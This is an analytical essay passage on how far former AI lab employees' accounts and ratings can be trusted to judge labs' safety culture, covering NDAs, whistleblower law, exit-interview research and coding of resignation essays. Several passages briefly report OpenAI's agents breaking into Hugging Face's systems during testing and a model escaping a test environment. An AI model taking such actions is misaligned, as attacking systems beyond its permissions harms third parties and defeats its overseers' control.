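OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork. That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had also been removing them from its standard agreements. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such a clause was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns.

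Those were public promises about standard terms, and an outsider can't tell from either what a particular person signed in 2026. OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements could matter, because people who negotiate their own exits tend to be senior and to have seen a lot. Very little is publicly known about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so a researcher comparing those companies can't be sure whether their former employees are free to talk.

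When a lab drops its non-disparagement clauses, its NDAs remain in place. These matter more if the lab doesn't publish its risk research. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. If he is right, some of what former employees know about risk has stayed confidential because OpenAI chose not to release it.

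A promise to stay silent can also keep deterring former employees after the company has abandoned it. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, argues that confidentiality agreements do harm even when employers don't enforce them. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr cite research in which workers tended to believe their contracts were enforceable even when they weren't. So a former employee who missed the email releasing them, or didn't trust it, may still act as though the clause applied.

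### What happened when states limited NDAs

Nobody has measured how much these contracts change what former AI lab employees say, but there is good evidence from ordinary US employers. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examines what happened to Glassdoor reviews after three states stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. California's law was the broadest, as it covered all unlawful acts in the workplace, specifically named non-disparagement agreements, and applied to contracts people had already signed.

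The same states were also raising their minimum wages and passing other laws on harassment, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not have worked. According to the 2022 draft, the economists compared industries where NDAs are common, such as finance, with industries in the same state where they are rarer, such as construction. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole state equally. They then compared how the gap between these industries changed with how it changed in states without NDA laws, which removes national trends in particular industries. Economists call this a triple-difference design.

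The draft's main estimate works out as follows:

effect on the average rating = −0.270 × 0.6 = −0.162 stars

The first number is the estimated effect in an industry where every worker has an NDA, compared with one where nobody does. The second is the share of workers with an NDA in an average industry. The fall is 4.7 per cent of the average rating of 3.478 stars.

In the published version, the fall is about 6 per cent, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Mentions of harassment rose 24 per cent. The "Cons" section of reviews grew about 8 per cent longer, while the "Pros" section stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

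Sockin and colleagues think it unlikely that ratings fell because workplaces got worse, since employers who can no longer hide misconduct have more reason to prevent it. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If workplaces were improving while their ratings fell, the contracts had been holding back more criticism than the fall in ratings shows.

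The result is persuasive but not overwhelming. As a check, the 2022 draft reassigned the three laws to randomly chosen states 500 times, and about 5 per cent of the reassignments produced an estimate as negative as the real one. New Jersey's law, the narrowest, had no detectable effect by itself. California's had the largest effect, about 0.22 stars in an average industry.

The draft estimates that ratings from people who reviewed more than once fell by 11 per cent, more than twice the overall drop. This suggests that NDAs had also led people who did post to soften what they said. Some polite farewell posts from people leaving AI labs may have been softened for the same reason.

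The spread of ratings between employers also widened, which matters for ranking labs. If contracts protect bad employers' reputations more than good ones', they narrow the gaps between scores, and a ranking based on what people are willing to say will miss real differences. According to the Upjohn Institute, the published study found that the fall was concentrated among employers whose ratings were already low. The 2022 draft had found no significant difference between low-rated and high-rated employers, and described its results on spread as noisy. The evidence on spread is therefore weaker than the evidence that the average fell.

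These findings may not carry over directly to AI labs. Contracts may deter a former lab employee who writes an essay under their own name more than an anonymous Glassdoor reviewer. The three laws protected people who described unlawful conduct, but rushing a safety test may not break any law. This helps explain how OpenAI's exit terms could exist in California five years after that state's reform.

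### Do NDAs silence current staff more?

In a footnote to the 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues say that current and short-serving employees are less likely to speak out when NDAs bind them, though the draft's own figures support this only weakly. If they are right, former employees would be freer to speak than current ones, which would help the case for using them as raters.

In an average industry, the laws lowered current employees' ratings by about 0.15 stars and former employees' by about 0.12. The difference between those two drops could easily be chance (p = 0.50). Before the laws, current employees' ratings averaged 3.87 stars and former employees' averaged 3.02, so each group's ratings fell by roughly 4 per cent. The laws narrowed the 0.85-star gap between the groups by only about 0.04 stars, so most of it must have other causes.

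The finding on length of service is a little stronger. Ratings fell more among people with two years' service or less than among those with more (p = 0.04). But this was one of six such comparisons, and if there were no real differences, six independent tests would still have about a one in four chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

An NDA binds people before and after they leave, which may explain why current and former employees responded alike. Leaving does remove the risk of being fired.

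### The October 2026 dismissals

That risk became visible at OpenAI on 1 October 2026, when the company said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

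OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that, according to Korbak, OpenAI had said verbally that the reason was the way Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.

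A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to the press and said they didn't believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that senior people had appeared to support the work. They also wrote that Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message but reported it within minutes.

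OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company cited a breach of trust and a violation of clear policies, but gave no specifics. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The three acknowledge dealing with outsiders, sharing edited materials and opening the wrong email, but say that all of it was authorised, normal or accidental. Deciding between these accounts would require knowing what the three allegedly disclosed, to whom, and what the rules said at the time, none of which is public. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. The public record also doesn't show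 whether any of the three signed an exit agreement.

Korbak and colleagues also claim that the dismissals have made people they used to work with afraid to speak. They made this claim about how widespread the fear was a week later, when they no longer worked at the lab and had reason to believe it. But their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because staff can be deterred simply by being unable to rule out that somebody lost a job for talking to outsiders. A lab that holds dangerous secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details, but vague explanations still leave the remaining staff unsure what the dismissals were for.

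Woo and Palazzolo reported an earlier case in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, one of them Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Two episodes don't establish that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly than others. To judge that, one would need to know how many other employees it dismisses for leaks.

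A safety-culture survey from an outside group is awkward for a researcher because it asks current staff to do something close to what Korbak says led to dismissal. Former employees don't face that risk. The three published a fairly detailed account within a week of losing their jobs. The account covered mailboxes, permissions and reporting lines rather than how any model works.

### What whistleblower law covers

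The main AI-specific law in the United States is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or retaliation to prevent certain disclosures by employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The disclosure must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

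Each of those conditions excludes people a panel would want. Many engineers who see how launch decisions are made have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. The definition mentions employees but not former employees, so people who have left can't be confident it covers them. Outside researchers aren't on the list of recipients, and a statement like "safety came second to shipping" is unlikely to count as describing a specific and substantial danger.

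The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities and violations to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025, and a researcher should check its current status before promising raters any protection. Even if it became law, it would not cover answers to a questionnaire, because it protects only reports to those recipients.

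European Union law gives former employees more protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who learned of a breach in a job they have since left, and from August 2026 the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The directive can also protect public disclosure, but normally only after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent. However, it covers only breaches of law, and most of the people a panel would approach worked in California or London, outside the EU.

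Officials can publicly invite disclosures that whistleblower protections don't cover. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, was due to testify to New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who has urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. A city council isn't one of the recipients named in SB 53, though other legal protections may apply to testimony before a legislature.

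A former employee who reports a catastrophic danger to an authority may have some legal protection, but one who rates their lab's safety culture 2 out of 5 for a researcher has almost none. Whistleblower law exists to bring serious wrongdoing to the attention of people who can stop it, not to protect survey answers. For most panel ratings, former employees will have to rely on the terms of their contracts and the lab's goodwill.

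### Silence is missing data

Former employees who say nothing may still have complaints that their contracts keep them from voicing. Suppose that Labs A and B each have 100 leavers, and that only those worried about safety speak publicly. At Lab A, 20 are worried and half of them speak, giving ten accounts. At Lab B, 30 are worried, but stricter exit terms mean that only a tenth of them speak, giving three. Treating silence as a lack of complaints would make Lab B's safety culture look better than Lab A's, even though more of its leavers were worried.

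Ranking the labs by their raw number of critics again gives the wrong order. Among former employees who stayed silent, 10 of 90 from Lab A (11 per cent) are worried, compared with 27 of 97 from Lab B (28 per cent).

Now suppose that worried leavers would rate their lab 2 and all the others would rate it 4. The true averages are:

Lab A = (20 × 2 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 3.60

Lab B = (30 × 2 + 70 × 4) / 100 = 3.40

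A researcher who counts silence as approval and gives a 4 to every former employee who stays silent gets 3.80 for Lab A and 3.94 for Lab B. Both scores are too high, and they are in the wrong order because the error raises the score more for Lab B, which has the stricter contracts.

Inverse-probability weighting would need the true speaking rates, which researchers rarely have. Without them, the honest entry for a silent leaver is a blank.

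### Recording what people cannot say

Before asking about the lab, researchers should ask each rater whether they are under an NDA or a non-disparagement agreement, whether they still hold equity in the company, and whether they believe the company could cancel that equity or stop them selling it. The answers can at least show why raters leave later questions blank. Raters' beliefs matter as much as the contract, since people act on what they think they signed. The question about agreements needs its own "cannot answer" option, because some agreements, like OpenAI's before May 2024, forbid people who sign them to admit that the agreements exist.

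All the other questions should also offer "cannot answer" as an option separate from "don't know". Otherwise, a blank could come from a former recruiter who never saw a launch decision or from a former safety lead who saw ten but can't discuss them.

The researchers should then publish each lab's "cannot answer" rate next to its score. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that 40 former employees from each of two labs take part. At Lab A, four choose "cannot answer" and the other 36 average 3.0. At Lab B, 16 choose it and the other 24 average 3.4. Lab B has the higher score, but if everyone who couldn't answer would have given a 2, the full averages would be 2.90 for Lab A and 2.84 for Lab B. That assumption is pessimistic, though not absurd when the contract forbids only criticism.

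A high rate may reflect a zealous legal department, or many former employees who worked on security and have real secrets to keep, so it is not in itself evidence of a poor safety culture.

Careful wording can reduce the number of questions that raters leave blank. Answering "Which tests did the model fail before launch?" would mean disclosing confidential information. "In your last year there, did you ever keep a safety concern to yourself because you thought raising it would harm your career?" is about the rater's own conduct, and most people could answer it without revealing anything about a model. The same is true of questions about whether colleagues could disagree with a manager, or whether anyone told the rater what happened to a concern they had raised.

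Wording questions carefully helps raters avoid breaching NDAs, but not non-disparagement agreements, because an honest answer to an innocuous question can still be unflattering. Researchers could ask every lab to sign the same short waiver, promising not to enforce non-disparagement terms, or take away or restrict anyone's equity, over answers given to the panel. They should publish which labs signed and send the waiver to the raters, who may not believe the promise without seeing it.

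## Grievance, loyalty and later interests

Even if every lab signed such a waiver and every former employee trusted it, raters' feelings about the lab they left and their plans for what comes next could still distort accounts they sincerely believe. Without inventing anything, an angry former employee might remember the bad meetings better than the good ones and assume the worst about why a manager said no.

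Most of the motives people worry about make accounts harsher. Someone who argued unsuccessfully for delaying a launch knows their own reasons better than the other side's, and may never have seen the evidence that decided the matter. Being fired is humiliating and sometimes leads to a lawsuit, in which evidence of the lab's failings may be worth money. People who resign have a reason to see the lab as reckless, because recklessness justifies giving up a well-paid job better than annoyance does. Former employees may later work for a rival lab or a campaign group, either of which could benefit from bad news about their old employer.

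The way an employer handles an exit can create a new grievance. Kulik, Rae and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Still be Friends?*, interviewed people who had recently resigned from full-time jobs. Those who left for outside reasons, such as a course of study, usually got a good response from their managers and wanted to stay in touch. Those who left over problems at work tended to hint at first and speak plainly only later, and their managers' responses sometimes produced what the researchers call a "vendetta effect". They also cite a study of people who had lost their jobs, in which the exit was twice as likely as the entire period of employment to influence the decision to sue. A leaver's anger may therefore have more to do with the exit than with the years before it.

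Whether former employees resigned or were dismissed is an imperfect guide to whether they are contented or aggrieved. Campion (1991) points out in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* that some people agree to quit before their employer can fire them, and that personnel records may show "quit" to spare everyone embarrassment.

Loyalty gets less attention than grievance, though it can distort an account just as much. Former employees have friends at the lab whose work they don't want to criticize. They may own shares in the lab, need a reference from it, or hope to go back. Some are also proud of what they did there, and a person who spent four years building a lab's safety process will be reluctant to say that it was mostly for show.

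### What leavers tell their employers

Personnel researchers have studied leavers' candour for decades, mostly through the exit interview, a conversation in someone's last days at work about why they are leaving. In *Validity of Exit Interviews* (1969), Lefkowitz and Katz compared the reasons people gave in these interviews with those they gave in a questionnaire several months later. The reasons differed for 59 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire. According to König, Richter and Isak in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints*, the leavers appeared to have held back opinions and given more socially acceptable reasons in the interviews.

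Zarandona and Camuso made the same kind of comparison in 1985 and also found distorted answers. Giacalone (1988) recounts in *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* that they suggested leavers have no incentive to be honest and may fear retribution. Hinrichs studied professional staff over three successive years. The distribution of reasons for leaving that managers collected in exit interviews did not correlate significantly with the distribution in later postal questionnaires.

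Campion's own study covered a year of departures from a university. For 278 leavers, Campion compared the personnel file, the supervisor's answers and the leaver's answers, which were collected three to 15 months after the departure. Dissatisfaction with supervision made up 0.4 per cent of the reasons in the files and 9.5 per cent of the reasons leavers gave. The gap shows that complaints about supervisors seldom reached the record. It doesn't show that leavers lied, because supervisors had filled in the forms and could enter only one reason. Even in a confidential questionnaire with room for several reasons, only 0.3 per cent of the reasons supervisors gave were about supervision. A lab's own files would therefore be rather weak evidence that its safety staff left for better pay.

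People seem to reveal less about the parts of a job they are unhappy with. Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988), in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews*, asked 99 employees how they felt about 12 aspects of their jobs and how much of that they would reveal to a personnel specialist if they resigned. On a scale where 5 meant revealing everything, people with better feelings about their immediate supervisor averaged 4.26, and people with worse feelings averaged 3.48. When the topic was senior management, managers who thought well of it averaged 4.50, while managers who thought less well of it averaged 3.25. Other staff averaged about 3.25 whatever their opinion of it. These employees were imagining an exit, which is much easier than going through one. But if the pattern is real, what managers reveal about senior management will lean towards praise. That is a problem for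 a study of AI labs, where the people who saw launch decisions up close were often managers.

In *Exit Interviews*, Johns spoke to ten editorial staff who were actually leaving their jobs at one publisher. All ten tried to stay on good terms with the publisher and worried that their comments could hurt colleagues who were staying. One wanted a reference from his manager, and another thought she might come back. Seven still considered the interview a good way to voice complaints. Johns worked in the publisher's human resources department, which probably made the interviewees more guarded.

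So leavers tend to be too kind when talking to their employer. In practice, some of their dependence on the company continues after they leave, even though much of the appeal of former employees as raters is their independence.

The comparisons over time show that people's reasons change, but they don't establish which answer is honest. Most of the researchers assume it is the later one, and it may well be, but several months is also long enough to settle on a better story. Workforce, a trade publication, suggests that people may not have fully examined their strongest feelings by the day they leave, in which case the first answer could be honest but incomplete.

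### A good farewell buys some silence

König and colleagues think employers hold exit interviews to leave a good last impression, whatever they learn, and that researchers have misunderstood this purpose. They surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job, 67 of whom had had an exit interview. Those 67 averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale of residual commitment, meaning attachment to the former employer, compared with 2.37 for the rest. The scale covered pride in having worked there and willingness to return. People who'd had an interview also reported complaining less about the employer, at 2.03 against 2.30.

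The result is correlational, as König and colleagues acknowledge. Of the people who resigned politely, 60 of 131 (46 per cent) got an interview, compared with 7 of 33 (21 per cent) of those who left angrily, abruptly or without explanation. Employers may simply have offered interviews to the people who already liked them. The sample was also slightly too small to reliably detect a difference in complaining of the size observed.

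If the way a lab handles departures affects how former employees rate it, their ratings would be harder to use for ranking labs. A lab that immediately cuts off leavers' email would draw more criticism than one that gives each leaver a friendly meeting with their manager, even if both treated risk the same way. How a company treats people who leave is part of its culture in the everyday sense, but it has little to do with whether the company would delay a dangerous model.

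### Does the kindness carry over to public accounts?

Former researchers who write publicly about a lab probably keep some of the restraint that departing employees show in exit interviews. They still have friends at the lab and work in an industry where a handful of companies do most of the hiring. But someone who publicly accuses a lab of recklessness has probably given up on a reference from it, and the people most worried about references will not have posted at all. Reporters and campaigners also want to hear what went wrong, whereas a personnel manager would rather hear that everything was fine.

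The exit research therefore applies much better to polite goodbyes than to public criticism, and it can't be used to argue that public critics are, if anything, understating the problem. A departing employee who thanks brilliant colleagues and mentions an exciting next chapter has told a researcher almost nothing about how the lab handles risk.

A confidential panel rating falls between the two, and its design can reduce the pull in both directions. *The Use of Exit Interviews in the U.S Lodging Industry* (Deale, Stalcup and colleagues, 2008) cites research by Feldman and Klaas in which people gave their reasons for leaving more accurately when the employer kept the answers confidential and used them only in aggregate. A leaver with shares also has little to lose financially by being frank, because one anonymous score among 40 won't hurt the share price, though a public accusation from a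 well-known scientist conceivably might.

Who asks the questions may matter more than how people feel about the company. In Giacalone's experiment, another 99 workers role-played someone who had resigned. Those told to like and trust the personnel manager were more willing to talk on eight of 12 topics. On job stress, they scored 3.93 out of 5, against 2.94 for the others. Being told to like or dislike the company clearly affected willingness to talk on only one topic. Role-play is a weak guide to real exits, but the finding suggests that a panel run by a campaign group would get its fullest answers from people who already trust campaigners. A panel run by a consultancy that works for the labs would have the opposite bias.

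Some subjects will be hard for former employees to discuss no matter who asks. Skeaton and Ford (2018), in *Exit Interviews*, found that people are less likely to disclose interpersonal problems than problems with the job's context. Some safety problems, such as "My director ignored the red-team results", are also interpersonal, so former employees may be less likely to disclose them.

### Jan Leike's move to Anthropic

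Leike's 2024 statement that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" at OpenAI is among the best-known public accounts by a former lab employee. Leike then joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Goldman (2024) noted at the time, in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, that former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic over concerns about safety. A story about OpenAI neglecting safety is therefore good for Anthropic's reputation.

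Leike's move to Anthropic does little to show that his statement about OpenAI was wrong. A safety researcher who sincerely believed that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety would look for a lab that seemed to care more. A researcher who wanted to please a future employer would make the same move, so it doesn't help much in telling the two motives apart. It does count against the accusation that Leike objected to building advanced AI at all, because Anthropic builds it too.

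Leike made the statement while leaving OpenAI. Anything Leike said about OpenAI later, while employed by Anthropic, would deserve less weight, and so would a score comparing the two labs. For a panel's purposes, someone in that position is a former employee of one lab and a current employee of the other.

A better objection than Leike's move to Anthropic is that he co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and heads of department generally think their department deserves more. Goldman mentioned reports that OpenAI had failed to give the team computing power it had promised. That is an event claim, and records of the promise and of what the team received would settle it, regardless of who employs Leike now. Explaining any shortfall takes judgement, since safety may have lost out to products or computing power may have been scarce for everyone. Leike's view on that question should be weighed with his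 role as the team's co-leader in mind.

### What a motive can prove

There are stronger reasons to discount these former employees' judgments than the word "disgruntled" suggests. OpenAI's early staff came from AI research and safety circles and joined a noncommercial lab. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, hundreds of new people arrived, often with backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, according to Goldman. A critic can say that the early staff lost a contest over what kind of company OpenAI would be, and now describe their defeat as a decline in safety. Some had joined because they thought advanced AI might kill everyone. Nearly any launch looks hasty to a person who believes that, so they had partly made up their minds before they saw how the lab behaved. Their agreement adds little if they arrived with the same beliefs. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Goldman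 that some of OpenAI's problems are common in any start-up growing that fast, and someone who has only worked at OpenAI may not know that.

The reply is that a motive to speak explains why one former employee wrote an essay and a colleague didn't, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. Labs have motives too, with far more money behind them, and nobody suggests ignoring everything they say about themselves. If strong concern about catastrophe disqualifies a rater, a strong belief that catastrophe is far-fetched should as well. Excluding both groups would leave only people who had not thought much about the question.

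I think the reply holds fully for claims about events, where someone can check the logs. It holds only partly for judgements, because readers have less to go on besides the person's word, so a motive should reduce the weight of the account. We can roughly estimate that weight from how much likelier the person would be to criticise a poor safety culture than a good one. The numbers below are invented.

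| Leaver | Chance of criticising a poor culture | Chance of criticising a good culture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later interest | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| New job at a rival | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| Large shareholding in the lab | 30% | 3% | 10 |

Suppose a researcher initially thinks a poor culture and a good one are equally likely. Criticism from the leaver with no later interest raises the probability of a poor culture to about 86 per cent, while criticism from the rival's new recruit raises it to about 67 per cent. The recruit's criticism is weaker evidence, but it still counts against the lab. It could count in the lab's favour only if people who join rivals were more likely to criticise good cultures than poor ones, which is hard to believe.

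The shareholder's criticism is the most persuasive because it goes against their interest. It raises the probability of a poor culture from 50 to 91 per cent. Their silence is weak evidence of a good culture, since it lowers the probability of a poor one only to 42 per cent, whereas silence from the leaver with no later interest would lower it to 31.

Nobody knows the true percentages for any real former employee. The arithmetic is still a useful check on intuition, because it is easy to assume that a salary from a rival lab makes someone's testimony worthless. People who move between labs may also own shares in both, so a panel should ask about each holding separately.

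### Testing an account for motive

An assessor can often check when a former employee first complained, even though the motive can't be observed directly. A complaint made in writing while the person was still employed, before any dismissal or job offer, can't have been invented to justify either. Leike ran a team, so if OpenAI broke a promise of computing power, there should be messages from the time about the missing computing power.

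The absence of an earlier complaint is much weaker evidence, because people are careful about what they say while they still have a manager. Stehlík (2024), in *Are people during exit surveys more honest in their responses*, compared leavers' exit surveys with the last staff survey each had completed. Leavers who gave their manager as the main reason for quitting had rated that manager lower in the staff survey than other leavers had rated theirs, but this link was weaker the earlier they had answered the staff survey. Complaints about flexible working and career growth didn't show this pattern. Stehlík takes this as a tentative sign that people hide their opinion of a manager until they have decided to leave. Another possible explanation is that relations with managers break down suddenly. The data also came only from people willing to fill in both surveys.

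It is also useful to consider what a critic gave up. Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of a personal fortune rather than sign OpenAI's exit terms, which makes it very hard to believe that the criticism was for show, though sincere critics can still be wrong. An assessor should also consider what a critic gained, since a book contract or a job in advocacy can make up for some of what was lost by resigning.

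A former employee's account is also easier to trust if it gives the lab some credit than if it only criticizes. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in the same month as Leike, wrote that tech companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them. Krueger's exit note also said that many people at OpenAI were still working on policy and ethics, including on its preparedness framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models. Writers can add praise just to seem fair, so credit counts for more when it weakens the writer's own argument.

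Agreement is most informative between people whose interests conflict. If a former employee who joined a rival and another who still holds shares in the lab both say that managers overrode a failed safety test, neither the salary nor the shares can explain their agreement. But each must have seen it separately rather than read the other's posts. Hubinger's support for parts of Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was stronger evidence than support from someone at OpenAI would have been, because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic.

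A final check is whether a former employee's account has grown harsher over time. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. For example, an engineer might mention in passing that a test environment looks a little loose. If a model breaks out of it a year later, the engineer may remember giving a clear warning that managers ignored. Each retelling to a sympathetic audience makes the engineer more certain of that memory. Memories can also soften, particularly if the former lab's shares have risen in value.

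Hardening is difficult to interpret because people in the exit-interview studies also became more critical once they were safely out. New details, such as a date, a document or the name of someone else in the room, suggest that a person now feels free to talk. If the facts are the same and only the wording is harsher, hindsight is the likelier explanation. A panel can make this comparison easier by recording each rater's answers soon after they leave, asking the same questions a year later and keeping both sets.

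### Why the aggrieved belong on the panel

Most employees never find out whether a lab's safety process works, because they raise nothing serious and leave with only a vague impression that there was a process. Those who raised a concern did test it, and those it failed had good reason to be angry. Excluding everyone who left in a dispute would be simpler, but it would leave out people who saw the process fail.

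Suppose 20 former employees of a lab each raised a serious safety concern while they worked there. The lab handled eight of the concerns well and 12 badly, a failure rate of 60 per cent. Ten of the 12 people whose concerns it handled badly left with a grievance, as did one of the other eight. If a researcher excludes everyone with a grievance, nine people remain, two of whom had a bad experience, and the failure rate appears to be 22 per cent. The worse a lab treats people who raise concerns, the more evidence this rule excludes. The rule would also let a lab disqualify a critic by firing them.

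The panel can keep these people without accepting their verdicts. A lab with a good process will sometimes consider a concern properly and reject it, and the person who raised it may call that a failure. So the panel should ask who received the concern, whether anyone with the power to act on it replied, and what reasons they gave. It should also ask what the grievance was about. Resentment over a missed promotion is a reason for caution about everything the person says, but resentment over an ignored safety report may be part of what the panel is trying to measure.

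Researchers can publish each lab's average with and without the raters who left in a dispute. If excluding them raises Lab A's average from 2.4 to 3.3 but hardly changes Lab B's, the next step is to find out what happened to those people at Lab A.

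## Turning accounts into ratings

Former employees who write about their lab almost never give its safety culture a score. A researcher can infer one from their published accounts, or recruit a panel of former employees and ask them for ratings. Using published accounts is cheaper and needs nobody's cooperation, but it yields much less information.

### Coding a resignation essay

Coding a text means sorting its statements by written rules, so that a second person following the same rules should reach much the same result. The coder splits the account into single claims, because one sentence often contains several. For each claim, the coder records whether the writer saw what it describes first-hand, heard about it, inferred it or forecast it. The coder also records the date, the team and the aspect of safety culture involved, such as whether launches wait for safety work or what happens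 to people who raise concerns. Only claims that bear on the culture of the writer's own lab receive a score, here from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Two coders work separately, then compare their sheets.

David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, shows how much judgement it takes to turn an account into a rating. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The essay's title mentions no behaviour, so coders should score the claims behind it instead, even though the title looks easiest to score and Robinson stood by the phrase a week later on NPR, as Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson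 warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

The table codes seven claims from press coverage by Reuters, Deccan Chronicle and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The scores are only illustrations. Actual coding should draw on the whole essay, since reporters pick the most striking lines.

| Claim | Basis | Period and team | Aspect of culture | Score |
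|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", finding problems and then improving its guardrails | Seen | 2023–26, launches | Learning from failure | 3 |
| This approach guarantees periodic failures | Inferred | No period, whole company | None | None |
| OpenAI failed to stop its AI going rogue in testing | Heard | Recent, model testing | Unclear | None |
| OpenAI's care falls short of what is needed | Inferred | To 2026, launches | Safety against speed | 2 |
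| Colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes | Seen | 2023–26, own colleagues | Safety against speed | 2 |
| Colleagues "try to make good choices" | Seen | 2023–26, own colleagues | Individual intentions | 4 |
| AI companies in general are not "nearly careful enough" | Inferred | Whole industry | None | None |

OpenAI calls its method "iterative deployment", and many safety questionnaires would reward a company for looking for problems and fixing them, so calling the method "trial and error" is less damning than it sounds. Robinson objects that the method makes failures certain, and that they grow as the models become more capable. This is an argument about the method and doesn't describe anything further that anyone at OpenAI did, so it gets no score. The practice itself gets a 3, though a coder could defend a 2 or a 4.

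The testing failure, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, is an event claim. Robinson's job was to write up launches, so coders should mark the claim as heard unless the essay puts him on the team that ran the tests. The break-in would be strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities if it followed an ignored warning, but weak evidence if it exploited a weakness nobody had thought of. Coders should leave the score blank until they know which it was.

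Robinson's judgement that care falls short bears most directly on culture. But he was judging against the level of care "that I believe is needed", and his models for it are nuclear plants and busy airports. A lab could fall far short of that standard and still be more careful than its rivals.

There is still good reason to take his judgement seriously. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, and decided while working there that he couldn't dismiss the catastrophic risks. The objection that safety staff arrive with their minds made up therefore fits him poorly. However, he isn't a programmer. He led the people who explained the models to outsiders, so he was close to many launches but must have learned much about them from engineers.

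Coders don't score his claim about AI companies in general. If they applied it to every lab, one former OpenAI employee would lower the ratings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well. The claim also can't help rank the companies, because it applies equally to all of them.

The four scores in the table average 2.75, but this depends on how Robinson divided up his sentences. The complaints about care and sprinting are nearly the same, and counting them once would raise the average to 3.0. If Robinson had left out his kind remark about colleagues, the average would have been 2.33. It is better to report each aspect separately (2 for safety against speed, 3 for learning from failure and 4 for individual intentions) and leave blank any the essay doesn't cover.

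### OpenAI's reply and the cancelled launch

Coders should apply the same rules to a company's answer. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", which is a claim about the company's habits. Pusateri also listed changes under way, including tighter security in research and testing environments and better real-time monitoring. These are partly promises, so they get no score yet. Companies don't usually make "significant changes" to safeguards they thought were adequate, so this part of the reply fits Robinson's criticism fairly well.

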